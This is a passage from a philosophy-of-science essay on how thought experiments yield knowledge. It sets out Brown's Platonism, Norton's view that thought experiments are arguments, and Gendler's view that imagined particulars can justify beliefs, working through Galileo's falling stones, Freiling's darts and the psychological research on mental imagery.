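Grundmann (2015), in *Platonism and the A Priori in Thought Experiments*, also reports the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom's objection that a constructive thought experiment counts as Platonic only if someone already held a rival theory. If an earlier writer had published a false law of slopes, Stevin's chain would have refuted it and so become Platonic, although the reasoning would have been the same. Yet Brown says that the chain relies on background knowledge that there is no perpetual motion. It would be strange if the source of our knowledge depended on whether someone had already proposed a rival theory.

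### No new data, and not a logical truth

Grundmann writes out Brown's main argument in roughly these steps:

1. Galileo's thought experiment gives us knowledge of how bodies fall.
2. No new observations enter between Aristotle's theory and Galileo's.
3. Knowledge that people gain without new observations is a priori.
4. It is not a logical truth that all bodies fall at the same speed.
5. So the thought experiment gives us a priori knowledge of nature, and not just of logic.

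Brown supports step 4 with the example that bodies might have fallen according to their colour, with red things falling faster than blue ones. This is not contradictory, and Galileo's thought experiment could not refute it, because sticking two red things together does not make something redder.

The example depends on the distinction between extensive and intensive properties. An extensive property, such as weight, adds up when one joins two bodies, so two 50-kilogram bodies make one of 100 kilograms. An intensive property, such as temperature, does not, so joining two bodies at 50 degrees does not produce one at 100 degrees. Galileo's contradiction requires an extensive property, because the tied stones must have more of it than either stone alone for the theory under attack to predict that they fall faster.

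Brown thinks Galileo's method works against any theory that makes speed depend on an extensive property. Suppose someone held that bodies with greater volume fall faster. A large ball tied to a small one has a greater volume than the large ball alone, so the pair should fall faster, but the small ball should also hold the large one back. Brown finds this general result "clear as day" and says that it goes too far beyond anything we have experienced to come from empirical premises. He leaves readers to work out whether the method would also refute the "fifth force" that some physicists once proposed, which would make bodies fall at slightly different rates depending on their chemical composition. It seems not, since two pieces of aluminium tied together are still just aluminium, and physicists had to look for the force with instruments.

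The general result is less secure than Brown suggests, because it also assumes that a joined body falls at a speed between those of its parts. Grundmann asks why an Aristotelian shouldn't say instead that the joined body falls faster than either part. Raindrops behave like this. Large ones generally fall faster than small ones, and when two merge, the new drop falls faster than either did before. Here speed increases with an extensive property, and no contradiction follows. People probably expect the small stone to hold back the large one because of their experience of pulling slow things along behind fast ones.

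Step 3 is also doubtful. Someone who knows that a film ends at half past ten and the last bus leaves at ten can work out that they will have to walk home. They learn something new without a new observation, but their knowledge still rests on the timetable. Brown admits that Galileo's thought experiment contains empirical knowledge, so he needs a reason to think this knowledge isn't enough to produce the result.

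Grundmann tries to repair the step on Brown's behalf. The Platonist could say that the new knowledge doesn't depend on old observations either, since it is hard to believe that everyone who follows Galileo knows a general rule about how the speeds of joined bodies combine. But this overlooks the possibility that experience trains our imagination without supplying a premise. A hiker who wonders whether they could jump across a stream may imagine the jump and judge correctly that they would make it. They may not be reasoning from any premise about streams and legs, but they can judge the distance only because they have jumped over things before. If imagination works this way in Galileo's case, the resulting knowledge is empirical even if the reader used no empirical premise. This counts against Brown, but it doesn't support Norton's claim that performing a thought experiment is carrying out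 an argument.

### How someone could perceive a law

Brown knows he has to explain how people could learn about nature without using their senses. His explanation combines two existing philosophical views, and he defends neither at length.

One is the logician Kurt Gödel's view of mathematics. He thought that mathematical objects such as sets exist independently of us, and that we have "something like a perception" of them. His evidence was that the axioms of set theory "force themselves upon us as being true". Like sight, this perception can mislead, and mathematicians test their theories against it much as physicists test theirs against observations. Brown calls it intuition, or seeing with the mind's eye.

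The other concerns what a law of nature is. David Hume thought that a law is just a regularity that people have noticed and come to expect. Brown objects that this makes laws depend on the existence of creatures with expectations. It also cannot distinguish laws from accidents. If every book that is ever in Bob's office is in English, we may come to expect the next one to be in English too, but no law of nature makes it so. In the 1970s and 1980s David Armstrong, Fred Dretske and Michael Tooley each proposed that a law is a relation between universals, meaning general properties such as being a raven or being black. If it is a law that all Fs are G, then the property F necessitates the property G:

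N(F, G)

The law that F necessitates G implies that all Fs are G, but that regularity does not imply the law. The relation is also contingent, so F might necessitate something else in other possible worlds. Brown prefers Tooley's version, in which universals exist outside space and time.

He then combines the two views. We can perceive mathematical objects, which are abstract, and laws are abstract objects too, so we might also be able to perceive laws. Thought experiments seem to be where this happens. On this account a thought experiment resembles a real one. A reader of Galileo perceives something and then states a law, much as a chemist looks at litmus paper and then states a result. Brown and Norton agree that the reader "sees" falling stones in imagination, but they disagree about whether the reader also perceives a law.

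Brown says only that this is possible, and he is right to be cautious. Grundmann points out that the same reasoning would show that we can see ultraviolet light, since we can see some light waves and ultraviolet light consists of light waves. If the argument is instead read as inductive, so that its conclusion is only likely, mathematical objects and laws would have to be alike in the relevant way. On Brown's own account, they differ in a way that matters, because laws, unlike mathematical truths, could have been otherwise. Grundmann argues that knowing which laws hold in the actual world requires knowing something about that world, which takes experience.

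Brown could avoid this objection by saying that laws are necessary after all. Some philosophers believe this, though usually as part of an empiricist outlook. But we can easily conceive of different laws, for instance of light travelling twice as fast as it does, and someone who thinks the laws are necessary must say that these are conceivable but impossible. Brown cannot easily say this, because in his example of bodies that fall according to colour, he asks us to conceive of a different law and accept that it could have held.

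### What carries Galileo's conclusion

The earlier discussion of Galileo's stones left open how a reader gets from "Aristotle is wrong" to "all bodies fall alike", which was step B. Brown thinks this is where the reader perceives the law. Norton thinks it is an inference, and Picha sets out his version of it:

- The speed of a falling body depends only on its weight.
- Speed is some rising function of weight, whatever its exact form.
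- If the function rises anywhere, there is a joined body that falls at a speed between those of its parts.
- This is incompatible with a rising function, because the joined body is heavier than either part.
- So the function is constant, and all bodies fall alike.

Picha takes "rising" to mean that speed increases whenever weight does. But refuting only that would leave open the possibility that heavier bodies fall more slowly. The inference needs the weaker premise that speed never decreases as weight increases, and with it the proof takes two lines. Let v(w) be the speed of a body of weight w. Suppose two bodies of weights a and b fall at different speeds, and b is heavier. Then, by the premise, v(a) < v(b).

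1. The joined body is heavier than b, and speed never falls as weight rises, so v(a + b) ≥ v(b).
2. The joined body falls at a speed between those of its parts, so v(a + b) < v(b), which contradicts line 1.

No two bodies can therefore fall at different speeds.

The proof is valid, but the notation v(w) already assumes that speed depends on weight alone. Without this assumption, the other premises allow bodies to fall at different speeds. In the young Galileo's theory, for example, speed in a vacuum depends on specific gravity, so bodies of different materials fall at different speeds. The theory still satisfies the other premises. It gives joined bodies of different materials an in-between speed, and among bodies of one material, speed never decreases as weight increases, because it stays the same.

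Galileo's printed conclusion, about bodies of the same material, needs much less to support it. Suppose a boulder is made of a thousand equal pieces of stone. Dropped separately, the pieces all fall at the same speed, because they are alike. If they are joined, no piece slows or speeds up the others, so the boulder falls at that speed too. This argument is close to Benedetti's case of the two bricks, and it makes no reference to Aristotle's theory. It is sound as long as we ignore the air, but we can't infer from it how fast a boulder of cork falls.

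Air is a problem for the broader conclusion too. Norton imagines attaching a parachute of thin gold leaf to a gold nugget. The parachute slows the nugget, and the two fall at a speed between their separate speeds. There is no contradiction, because the combination has a different shape from a solid nugget of the same weight and need not fall at the same speed. So in air, speed does not depend on weight alone. Norton thinks the assumption holds at best in special cases, such as very heavy, compact bodies in very thin media. Since Galileo's stones fall through a medium, Norton denies that Galileo was entitled to the last step, calling it "a clumsy fudge or a stumble" in a passage that El Skaf quotes.

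Brown could reply that the reader perceives that nothing except weight could matter. However, Galileo himself knew the imagined case for years without perceiving this, and Brown concedes through his example of colour that the case does not exclude other causes. The conclusion looks obvious for a simpler reason. In Aristotle's theory, as Salviati presents it, bodies in the same medium have different speeds only because of their weights. Once weight makes no difference, nothing left in the story could make the speeds differ. According to Norton, Brown has denied that the reader is just making the simplest adjustment to Aristotle's theory. To show this, Brown would need readers who had other possible causes clearly in mind and still reached the conclusion from the stones alone.

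So step B follows if we assume that speed depends on weight alone, but not otherwise. Norton is therefore right about the logic, and the thought experiment does not establish the law Brown thinks it does.

Brown has also argued that no logic can represent a thought experiment that passes through a contradiction to a positive result. This is a problem for ordinary logic, in which every statement follows from a contradiction. But in some logics, a reasoner ranks premises by priority and, when they conflict, withdraws the lower-ranked ones along with anything that depended on them. These logics can model Galileo's thought experiment, but they don't explain why readers rank Aristotle's assumption below the others, which was the question in step A.

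### The staircase and the darts

Brown also looks for thought experiments that are not arguments in mathematics, where he can set aside whether the premises are empirical and ask only whether there is an argument at all. His easy example is the staircase picture of the sum 1 + 2 + … + n, and he calls the dispute over it a standoff. His best point may be that the staircase has a particular number of steps, yet it convinces people of the result for every n. But anyone who sees that each column sticks out above the diagonal by half a square, however many columns there are, has noticed something general that they could also put into words.

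His harder example, which the mathematician Christopher Freiling published in 1986, concerns the sizes of infinite sets. A set is countable if it is finite or if we can pair its members off with the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The set of points on a line is too large to be countable. The continuum hypothesis is that the number of points on a line is the next infinite number after the number of whole numbers. We can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms of set theory.

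Freiling's thought experiment is meant to show that the hypothesis is false. If it is true, we can arrange the points between 0 and 1 in a new order, unrelated to left and right, so that only countably many points come before any given point. The whole numbers are similar, since each has only finitely many before it and infinitely many after it. Now we throw two darts at the line, neither of which affects the other.

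1. One dart hits a point q. Only countably many points come before q in the new order.
2. The probability of hitting a countable set of points on a line is zero. So the other dart, which hits p, has a zero probability of landing before q.
3. The darts are interchangeable, so q also has a zero probability of coming before p.
4. But unless both darts hit the same point, which has a probability of zero too, one of the points must come before the other.

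An event with zero probability would therefore happen every time anyone threw two darts. Freiling concludes that the continuum hypothesis is false.

Brown argues that this can't be an argument of Norton's kind. It can't be a deduction from established premises, because the hypothesis is independent of them, and it feels too tight to be inductive. He concludes that it must involve an intuition, perhaps of the randomness and independence of the darts. Brown isn't sure where the intuition occurs, but he doesn't think that matters, since people can sort day-old chicks by sex on sight without knowing which visible differences they rely on. He also admits that only a minority of mathematicians accept Freiling's result.

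Norton replies that independence shows only that one cannot derive the result from the standard axioms without further premises. The darts story contains plenty of informal material that could supply those premises. For example, the claim that a dart cannot hit a countable set comes from an analogy with a real dartboard. The thinner the wires on the board, the less likely a dart is to hit one, and if they were infinitely thin, the probability would be zero.

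Norton also thinks that the thought experiment fails, and he identifies where. Freiling's reasoning depends on an axiom that is equivalent to the denial of the continuum hypothesis. According to the axiom, if a rule f assigns a countable set of numbers to every number, one can always find two numbers, x and y, neither of which belongs to the set assigned to the other. The darts support the claim that y lies outside f(x), because if x stays fixed, a random y will almost certainly miss the countable set f(x). But for x to lie outside f(y), y must also avoid every number whose assigned set contains x, and there may be too many of these for a random y to be almost certain to miss them.

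Freiling's own ordering is an example. Let f(x) contain x and all the points before it. With x fixed, a random y almost certainly comes after x, as the first half requires. But then x comes before y, so x is in f(y), and the second half fails. This would be absurd only if x also had zero probability of coming before y, and getting that result requires fixing y and letting x vary. Each calculation is correct for the point it holds fixed, but that does not justify combining them. In standard probability theory, if the continuum hypothesis is true, the event that one dart lands before the other in this order has no defined probability.

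Brown anticipates part of this. He says that he does not mean randomness as mathematicians define it inside set theory, because that concept would not refute the continuum hypothesis. He can therefore insist that we simply perceive the symmetry of the darts, and that mathematicians should change their axioms to respect it. Gödel did hope that new intuitions would one day settle the hypothesis. But by writing out the premises, Norton has identified exactly which step needs this extra assumption. Even if Freiling were right, the example would support intuition only in mathematics, and Brown extends it to laws of nature by an analogy that Grundmann gives good reasons to doubt.

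### When the perception fails

Norton's most pressing question is how anyone could tell a true perception of a law from a false one. The rod-and-slot thought experiment meets Brown's definition of a Platonic thought experiment, since it seems to refute length contraction and to establish that moving bodies keep their length. Norton explains the error by finding a false premise. If Brown used the same premise to explain why the perception failed, he would be repeating Norton's explanation, in which perception plays no part.

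Brown replies that ordinary sight sometimes fails too, and that people were right to trust it long before they knew about light and the retina. Even now, nobody can explain the last step, from brain activity to a conscious belief. Grundmann accepts that people can gain knowledge without understanding how, but notes that perceiving laws would involve the additional mystery of how something outside space and time could affect a brain.

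Norton agrees that people could trust their eyes before they had a theory of vision, but they had also learned when not to trust them. Everyone knows that sight gets worse in dim light, that covering one eye spoils only depth perception, and that things are easier to see from nearby. Norton recalls that Galileo criticised other observers for misreading a blurred image of Saturn and was sure that the bulges on either side of the planet were two separate stars. Astronomers with better telescopes later found that the bulges were a ring. Nobody knows of anything that would improve our perception of laws of nature as a better telescope or a brighter light improves sight. This is the strongest objection to Brown's view, because it applies even if laws are abstract objects and people sometimes do perceive them.

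Grundmann considers a defence for Platonists. If a fact could not have been otherwise, a method that leads us to believe it could not easily have given us a false belief through a change in the fact. The method may therefore be reliable even though the fact has no effect on us. This defence might work for mathematics, but it doesn't help with laws of nature as Brown understands them, since they could have been otherwise.

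Other critics question how much Brown's view would explain even if it were true. Häggqvist (2007), in *The A Priori Thesis*, objects that it covers only a very small class of thought experiments and so leaves most of the original puzzle unsolved. The objection is serious because even the main example of a Platonic thought experiment turns out not to clearly need separate treatment. Häggqvist adds that the proposed mechanism raises harder questions than it answers and seems to make thought experiments unnecessary. If people can perceive laws directly, it is unclear why they must first imagine two stones and a string. Grundmann asks why people with this ability have used it to discover so few laws. On Gödel's view, mathematicians would know all their axioms by intuition, but physicists still do nearly all their work with real experiments.

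Arthur (1999), in *On thought experiments as a priori science*, defends Brown's conclusion that certain thought experiments yield a priori knowledge, but does not think that they let us perceive universals. He thinks that when our description of a phenomenon leads to a contradiction, they help us notice the tacit assumptions responsible and suggest a new description that avoids it. In his view, this may require something that is not in the form of statements.

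## Gendler: an imagined particular can justify more than a general argument

Arthur's suggestion that a thought experiment can reveal the tacit assumptions behind a contradiction resembles one that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn made in 1964. In *A Function for Thought Experiment*, Kuhn asked how scientists could learn about the world from a case that contains no new data. He answered that a thought experiment can show people a fault in their concepts and how to repair it, and that they also learn about the world by repairing it.

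One of his examples comes from an earlier book of Galileo's, the *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632). Two bodies start together from the same height. One drops, and the other slides without friction down a slope that is, say, twice as long as it is high. The falling body seems faster, because it covers any given distance sooner after the start. But the sliding body takes twice as long to go twice as far, so their average speeds over the whole journey are equal. Galileo's speakers accept both answers before they notice the conflict. Kuhn blamed Aristotle's concept of speed, which did not separate average speed from speed at an instant.

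Kuhn thought this concept, unlike that of a square circle, could work in some possible world. If everything moved at a steady speed, the two ways of comparing speeds would always agree. So anyone who discovers that the concept is faulty also discovers that some things in our world change speed. People already had this information, since they had all seen falling things speed up, but they had not used it to examine what they meant by "faster".

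Gendler's Harvard dissertation, *Imaginary Exceptions* (1996), argues that people learn something new from an imagined case because it is unusual and they have to work out how to understand it. Galileo's two stones tied together with string are an example. A theory about falling bodies is easy to apply when it is clear what counts as one body, but it is unclear whether the tied stones count as one or two.

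### What Gendler denies

In her 1998 paper, Gendler argues against Norton's elimination thesis, which holds that an argument can always do without the imagined particulars. As Picha explains, Gendler first sets aside two readings that would settle the dispute too easily. One is that some general argument leads to the same conclusion. This is true. A student who knows that gravity pulls on a body in proportion to its mass, and that acceleration is force divided by mass, can work out that the mass cancels and that all bodies fall alike in a vacuum. But this student starts from Newton's laws, which Simplicio did not know.

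The other reading is that a general argument could convince anyone whom the thought experiment convinces. This is false, because some people can follow a story but not an abstract proof. But that difference is a fact about teaching, and Norton never denied it.

According to the elimination thesis, if reasoning about two stones justifies someone in believing a conclusion, a general argument from the same information would justify them too. Gendler denies this. *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* includes the condition "given the same initial information" to exclude arguments like the textbook one.

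She also draws a weaker conclusion from the stones than Brown does. El Skaf quotes her as saying they show only that natural speed is independent of weight. Her argument therefore does not need Brown's leap to a law for all bodies. It concerns step A, the choice of which assumption to give up once the contradiction appears.

### Four ways to save Aristotle

Gendler reduces the case against Aristotle to a very short general argument:

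1. Natural speed is mediative, meaning that joined bodies fall at a speed between their separate speeds.
2. Weight is additive, meaning that joined bodies weigh as much as the two together.
3. So natural speed is not directly proportional to weight.

Suppose the large stone has a weight of eight and a speed of eight, the small one has a weight of four and a speed of four, and the speed of the pair is the average, six. The pair weighs twelve, so if speed were proportional to weight it would fall at twelve. Gendler argues that an Aristotelian who has only this argument to deal with can keep the theory in any of four ways:

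- **Joined bodies have no definite natural speed.** The theory then applies only to single bodies and makes no prediction about the pair.
- **Joined bodies have no definite weight.** The pair may fall at six, but it has no weight for that speed to be out of proportion to.
- **It depends on whether the two bodies have become one.** While the stones are still two bodies, weight and speed both average, so the pair has a weight of six and a speed of six. If they become one body, both add up to twelve. Speed matches weight either way.
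- **It depends on how firmly the bodies are joined.** A loosely tied pair might have a weight and speed of seven, and a tightly bound pair a weight and speed of nine.

Picha's account of the third reply swaps the meanings of "united" and "unified" between its list and its explanation. The reply makes most sense if stones that are only tied together average and stones that are fused add.

All four replies are consistent, however odd they sound. To block them, the argument needs two more premises. The first is that weight and natural speed are physically determined, so joining two bodies cannot leave either quantity undefined. This rules out the first two replies. The second is that whether something counts as one body or two is not physically determined but depends on how we describe it. Since a description cannot change how fast anything falls, this rules out the other two. Gendler regards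 both premises as rough statements of assumptions that might have exceptions.

She holds that someone who imagines the stones dismisses all four replies without first accepting either premise. "No austere argumentative reconstruction will be able to do this," she writes in a passage that Picha quotes. Someone could join the stones with a thread, then with a rope, then with cement. If the pair's speed depends on whether the stones have become one body, it must jump from six to twelve at some point. If it depends on how firmly they are joined, tightening the knot would make them fall faster. Hardly anyone will believe either consequence.

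But an Aristotelian might well reject the general premise that what counts as one thing is only a matter of description, since Aristotle thought that an animal is one thing by nature and a heap is not. He could have thought this without expecting a tighter knot to make the stones fall faster. A person can have better grounds for a judgement about the stones than for the principle a general argument would derive it from, and this is the best reason to think that Gendler is right.

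### Norton on choosing the culprit

Norton largely agrees with Gendler that thought experiments reveal gaps in our concepts and indicate how to change them. But he thinks arguments can do this too, and gives examples from mathematics. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. This contradiction refuted the idea that every condition defines a set. Norton also cites Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete, which showed that truth in arithmetic differs from provability, and the nineteenth-century proofs that non-Euclidean geometry is as consistent as Euclid's.

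These examples show that an argument can force people to change their concepts, but they don't show that it tells them which change to make. Mathematicians had several ways to avoid the contradiction in Russell's paradox. Russell sorted sets into levels, while Ernst Zermelo restricted the rules for forming them. Galileo's readers have a similar freedom, as the four replies show, but they hardly ever use it.

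Norton's better reply is that a scene can lead readers to blame the wrong assumption, as the rod and slot does, so they cannot always trust what Gendler calls their "constructive participation" in an imagined case. Gendler could answer that readers' immediate judgements deserve more trust about stones than about a rod moving at close to the speed of light, because people have spent their lives tying, pulling and dropping things but have never handled such a rod.

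This would explain the difference between the two cases without appealing to logical form. But it is only a partial answer, because the same lifetime of experience makes many people sure that heavy things fall faster. Norton could also accept it and keep his own view by adding facts about what people have experienced to the reconstruction.

### Picha's general version

Picha thinks Gendler made the general argument look weak by stating it too briefly. His own version still contains no particular stones or speeds. Slightly simplified, it runs:

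1. The natural speed of falling bodies is proportional to their weight.
2. So a heavier body falls faster than a lighter one.
3. If two bodies are connected, the slower one slows the faster one down.
4. So two connected bodies of different weights fall more slowly than the heavier one alone.
5. Two connected bodies weigh more than the heavier one alone.
6. So, by step 1, they fall faster than the heavier one alone, which contradicts step 4.

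Gendler's short version leaves out step 1. Picha restores it because much of the argument's force comes from starting with the opponent's own premise, which an Aristotelian can hardly challenge. He also replaces the technical terms "mediative" and "additive" with everyday generalisations.

He uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument to explain why these generalisations do not need Gendler's two extra premises. In the argument "Peter is a librarian; librarians can read; so Peter can read", the first statement provides a fact, which Toulmin calls data. The second permits the step from that fact to the conclusion, and Toulmin calls it a warrant. If someone challenges a warrant, one can defend it with further statements, called its backing.

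Picha treats steps 3 and 5 as warrants and Gendler's extra premises as possible backing for them. But a statement that people could cite to defend a belief need not be the reason they hold it. Most people first believed Pythagoras's theorem because a teacher told them it was true, even if they later learned a proof. Similarly, Picha thinks people accept steps 3 and 5 because they learned as children that two things weigh more than one, and that holding a slower runner's hand slowed them down. They bring this experience to both the general argument and the story, so he concludes that both block the four replies equally well. On his account, the stones illustrate rules that readers already accept, but give no further reason to accept them.

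Picha is right that few people rely on metaphysical principles here. But merging raindrops are an exception to his step 3, as they are to Brown's general result about extensive properties. Someone who has thought of raindrops should doubt the general rule, yet can remain just as confident about two stones on a string. Picha also says that the stones help us understand that the familiar rules apply to free fall. If a reader was not already sure of that, the stones did more than illustrate a rule. They helped show that it covers free fall, which memories of running hand in hand do not show.

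Norton's side can repair the argument by replacing steps 3 and 5 with a weaker premise, because one pair of bodies is enough to refute Aristotle. The new premise is that at least one pair of bodies would make a heavier body when joined and, if the two fell at different speeds separately, would fall at an in-between speed when joined. Raindrops are no objection to this premise, and it doesn't mention stones. But if you ask people why they believe there is such a pair, they will probably describe one. So the argument doesn't need to mention the particulars, but the reader's justification for its main premise still comes from thinking about a particular case.

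Tyler Doggett, in *Intuition, Imagination, and Philosophical Methodology*, a review of Gendler's collected essays, raises a difficulty for her view. Gendler thinks that imagining something persuades and justifies differently depending on whether it is presented "concretely" or "abstractly". Doggett is not confident of understanding this distinction and thinks it may need more explanation. The distinction is hard to apply to Galileo's thought experiment. His stones have no colour, shape or place, and the "heavier body" and "lighter body" in Picha's version are only a little less definite. If Galileo's version justifies something that Picha's doesn't, Gendler should be able to say what a reader of Picha's version loses.

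### The same initial information

The dispute now depends on whether the "same initial information" included premises that a reader accepts only on meeting the case. Galileo's dialogue partly answers this. In the passage that the University of Virginia's *GALILEO ON ARISTOTLE AND ACCELERATION* reproduces, before anyone joins two stones, Simplicio grants that a body falling in a given medium has a speed fixed by nature. So he already accepts, as a general statement, the part of Gendler's first extra premise that concerns speed. If the pair is a body, he can no longer say that it has no definite speed.

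*Two Ways of Imagining Galileo's Experiment* (2021) argues that the usual interpretation of the thought experiment is implausible because it targets an Aristotelian principle with an extremely liberal idea of what a body is. The paper then looks for a way the thought experiment could challenge a principle with a narrower, more plausible idea. If the usual interpretation does stretch the idea too far, an Aristotelian who refuses to treat tied stones as one body is not just being stubborn. Readers who dismiss this reply must be relying on an assumption that Simplicio never stated.

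Whether readers had this extra premise all along depends on what counts as having information. If a person has only the information they could state when asked, then many readers lack the premise until they imagine the stones. In that case, the general argument from what they have is incomplete, and Gendler is right. But if a person has everything that experience has left in their memory, including what Mach called instinctive knowledge, then readers had the premise from the start. Norton can then include it as a tacit premise, and the general argument is as good as the story.

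Picha describes two views of knowledge that match these options. Internalists hold that people know something only if they have access to the reasons that justify it, so on their view a thought experiment that makes those reasons accessible produces new knowledge. Externalists hold that people can know things without being aware of the reasons, so for them the thought experiment only changes the form of knowledge that people already had.

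Norton allows tacit premises freely, so he needs the generous idea of information. This makes his thesis harder to refute but less informative. If anything a reader comes to accept while imagining a case counts as information the reader already had, it is hard to see how a thought experiment could ever go beyond that information.

The narrow idea is a problem for Gendler too, because ordinary questioning also brings out things that people know but haven't thought of. A good barrister gets a witness to mention facts that the witness had not considered important, and what the barrister then builds from those facts is still an argument. So Gendler needs a premise that people are justified in believing only because they considered the particular case, not just one that imagining the stones brought out. The judgement that a tighter knot makes no difference is the best candidate, but Norton could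 reply that it too rests on past experience with ropes and weights.

Camilleri (2014), in *Toward a constructivist epistemology of thought experiments in science*, takes a position between Norton's and Gendler's. He holds that performing a thought experiment cannot be reduced to the standard forms of deductive and inductive inference, but that a logical argument develops as the thinker works through it. He describes the process as self-interrogation, in which thinkers must reflect on what they already know and judge which assumptions are relevant and how they apply to the imagined case. This requires skills beyond the ability to make valid inferences.

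Galileo's dialogue fits this description well. When Simplicio objects that the small stone adds weight to the large one, Salviati has to consider what weight amounts to while both stones are falling, which makes the argument more detailed. Binini, Huemer and Molinari likewise hold that readers of Galileo's imagined cases critically assess his characters' perspectives rather than passively absorbing information.

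If Camilleri is right, a reconstruction can accurately record the finished argument but poorly describe what the thinker did. This counts against Norton's thesis 1b, that performing a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, but not against 1a. It doesn't fully support Gendler either. A skilled thinker may be better at finding the right premises, but that doesn't settle whether the imagined case justifies them.

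### Elephants in the living room

Gendler argues more directly in *Thought Experiments Rethought—and Reperceived*, her contribution to the 2002 symposium, published in 2004. She asks readers to think of their next-door neighbour's living room. If you painted the walls bright green, would they clash with the carpet? If you took out the furniture, could four elephants fit comfortably inside? If you then removed all but one elephant, would you have enough space to ride a bicycle without tipping over as you turned?

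Most people answer by picturing the room. Gendler thinks that they form what might be called quasi-observational beliefs, by inspecting a mental image and not by inference from premises. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People who consider these questions come to new beliefs about the world. Few of them had an opinion about elephants in that room before.
2. They form these beliefs by inspecting an image and not by drawing inferences.
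3. This way of forming beliefs can go wrong, but in some circumstances it is reliable enough to justify them.
4. So imagining a particular scene can justify a new belief about the world without an argument.

For step 2 she also cites psychological research, including experiments in which people rotate shapes in their minds.

Gendler agrees with Norton about what laws of nature are, and doesn't appeal to a realm of abstract laws outside space and time. She roughly agrees with Brown about how we learn from thought experiments, since she thinks it can be more like perceiving than inferring. But on her account, people inspect an image of a room, which they have put together from memories of things they have seen. Her view is therefore compatible with empiricism, and she doesn't have to explain how an abstract law could affect a brain.

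Of the three questions, the one about the elephants is the easiest for Norton to turn into an argument. If the room has an area of 30 square metres and each elephant needs eight, four of them will not fit. Few people know these figures, but a rough sense of the sizes would do as a premise. The bicycle question is harder, because the answer depends on what turning a bicycle feels like. Most cyclists could not say how tight a turn they can make at walking pace, though they can judge it well enough.

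The carpet is the hardest case. Few people have general rules about which colours clash, and any such rule would have exceptions for particular shades. People find out whether two colours clash by seeing them together, in the room or in their imagination. They could afterwards state the premise "That shade of green clashes with that shade of red", but they would believe it because of the image. An argument from this premise would only record a judgement they had already made.

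Norton would treat some mental images as templates, as he does with the fork, plate and knife, and count their use as a kind of logic. This works for the elephants, since any four objects of the same size and shape would fit or fail to fit in the same way. It is less clear what template would apply to the carpet. But people are probably worse at imagining how colours will look together than at judging the size of a room. Many have chosen paint without a sample and misjudged how it would look. So the carpet may be Gendler's best example of a belief that doesn't come from an argument and also her weakest example of a justified belief.

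Unlike Brown, Gendler has an answer to Norton's question about reliability. We can check our mental images by measuring the neighbour's room or holding a paint sample against the carpet, and so learn when to trust them.

However, the living-room examples concern one room, whereas scientific thought experiments support general claims about nature. The examples also differ considerably from Galileo's case, in which you can imagine the tied stones landing before the large stone, after it or at the same moment, perhaps with equal clarity. Someone who relied only on memories of dropping things would probably imagine heavy objects landing first, as Aristotle thought. Readers give up Aristotle's theory because they notice that it makes incompatible predictions about the same pair of stones, and this looks like following an argument.

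Stevin's chain is a better match. People who picture the loop of balls are sure that it will not start to move by itself, though most have never put the reason into words. Gendler can call this a quasi-observational belief, justified by their experience of real chains and weights. The rest of Stevin's reasoning, from the motionless loop to the law of slopes, is an argument. Norton could correctly reconstruct it with "The loop stays still" as the first premise, but if Gendler is right, the image helps justify that premise.

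This depends on step 2, a claim about how the mind works that people cannot confirm just by noticing that they have an image. Someone may picture the neighbour's room vividly while an inference they don't notice produces the answer.

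## Psychological evidence on imagining and inferring

Norton's thesis 1b is that performing a thought experiment is carrying out an argument. This is partly a claim about people's minds so, as Norton accepts, it is partly a matter for psychology. So is Gendler's claim that people can form beliefs by inspecting a mental image. Experiments can show how people form a belief, but they bear less directly on whether the belief is justified, because on that question they can only show how often a given way of forming beliefs leads to true ones.

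### Running a model of the situation

The best-known psychological alternative to thesis 1b comes from the philosopher of science Nancy Nersessian. In *Thought Experimenting as Mental Modeling*, she argues that a scientist who performs a thought experiment builds a mental model of a representative situation and then simulates what happens in it. In the case of Einstein's box, the reader follows the story's instructions to build a model of a box, a steady pull and a loose object. The reader then lets go of the object in the model, and it ends up on the floor. The reader puts the result into words only afterwards. Nersessian thinks people use the same ability to work out whether a large sofa will fit through a door. The paper's subtitle is "Empiricism without Logic", because the model draws on experience but running it is not a logical argument.

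The main difficulty is explaining how a model that isn't made of sentences can support a belief that is. A premise supports a conclusion because, if the premise is true, the conclusion must be true or is likely to be. A model of a box isn't true or false in the way a premise is. Maps suggest part of an answer. Someone can learn from a map that one town is north of another without reading a sentence about either, because the layout of the map matches the layout of the land. But a map reader can point to the part of the map that gave the answer and knows that somebody surveyed the land, while people who run a mental model often have nothing similar to point to.

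In *Learning through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo treat this ignorance as typical of simulation. Someone who draws an inference knows at least roughly which premises led to the conclusion and why they support it, but someone who simulates may not know what produced the result or what justifies it. Aronowitz and Lombrozo therefore conclude that simulation is not inference. They don't think it is observation either, because an imagined golf swing shows only where the golfer expects the ball to go. A golfer whose imagined shots always land too far to the left can discover this only by comparing them with real ones.

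People can partly overcome their ignorance by rerunning the simulation with changes to find out what makes a difference. Gendler's reader does this by imagining the stones joined with a thread, then a rope, then cement. Once the reader notices that the strength of the join makes no difference, they can state this as a premise. So a thought experiment may begin as a simulation and end as an argument.

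Norton doubts that scientific thought experiments depend on mental models, partly because a thought experiment has to be communicable in a few words and other people must be able to check its outcome. He thinks arguments meet these requirements better. Many thought experiments also have a calculation at their core. For example, Niels Bohr's version of Einstein's clock-in-a-box thought experiment consists essentially of calculating a relativistic correction to the timing of a process. These calculations are a good reason to think that the mental-model account doesn't cover every case. They are a weaker objection to applying it to Stevin's chain, where the reader can judge that the loop stays still without calculating anything.

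### Rotated blocks and tilted glasses

The classic experiment on mental imagery measured how long people take to compare two shapes. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. In half the pairs, the two objects had the same shape but usually different orientations. In the other half, one object was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could make them match. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and made mistakes on about 3 per cent of the pairs.

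When the shapes were the same, the time people needed rose linearly with the angle between them. It was about 1 second when the objects had the same orientation and between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. On average, people "rotated" the objects at roughly 60 degrees per second. Rotation in depth took no longer than rotation flat on the page, although it changes the drawing far more. All the participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other.

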